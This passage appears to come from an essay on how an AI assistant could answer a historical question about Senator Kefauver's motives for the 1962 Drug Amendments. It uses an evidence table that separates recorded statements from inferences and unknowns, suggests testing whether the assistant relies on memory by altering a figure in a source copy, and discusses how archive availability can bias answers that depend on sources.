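| Kefauver said that the bill was needed basically because of excessive prices and profits | His speech of 12 April 1961, on profits | Speech by the bill's author | Record |
| He argued that an effectiveness review would make doctors more willing to prescribe cheap generics, and that ineffective drugs could endanger patients | The same speech, on drug quality | Speech by the bill's author | Record |
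| Lower prices were his main reason for the effectiveness rule | The same speech, and McFadyen's introduction to the Ellenbogen interview | Speech and a historian's later view | Inference |
| Thalidomide helped the bill pass | Swann's interview, on the publicity of July 1962 | FDA historian's later account | Inference |
| The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness | Drug Amendments of 1962, on refusing new drugs | Statute | Record |
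| Whether Kefauver also wanted to run for president | None of these documents settles it | None | Unknown |

"Record" here means that the document contains the statement, not that the statement is true. The false claim that thalidomide led to the hearings cannot go in the table, because the dates in these documents rule it out. An assistant could still cite Time magazine for a false motive, but the reader would see that the source was a news report published after the law passed.

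The table can't show whether the assistant used these passages or added them afterwards. An office could test this roughly with Abbas and colleagues' method. Kefauver's speech gives the drug companies' profits as 18.1 percent of net worth. If staff changed the figure to 14.1 percent in a test copy and the assistant still reported 18.1 without mentioning the discrepancy, it would probably be relying on memory. But staff would learn little from one altered number about how the assistant chose a motive, and they would have to keep the altered copy out of the files.

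### What these answers cost

An answer like this is less satisfying than a story because it breaks up the narrative, labels some of the most interesting claims as inferences and may end with "unknown". People also trust longer explanations more, as Steyvers and colleagues found, so an official might prefer a confident account with less evidence. A two-sentence summary above the table keeps most of the convenience, but it has to express as much uncertainty as the table because someone may copy only the summary into a brief.

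An assistant can cite only sources it can access. In CIVI, average accuracy fell from 65.6 percent on federal questions to 56.7 percent on local ones, and the researchers suspect that models have been exposed to fewer local sources. This result concerns current web pages, so it is only indirect evidence about undigitised archives.

An assistant that requires a document for every claim could write a history that credits whoever left the most accessible papers. Congress printed Kefauver's speech, but Ellenbogen's claim that his department was already planning reforms might rest on internal files that nobody has scanned. The assistant would then tend to present Kefauver as the originator, even though each of its citations could be accurate. To make this visible, the answer should list the collections the assistant searched and any relevant ones it could not search, such as the department's own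 files.
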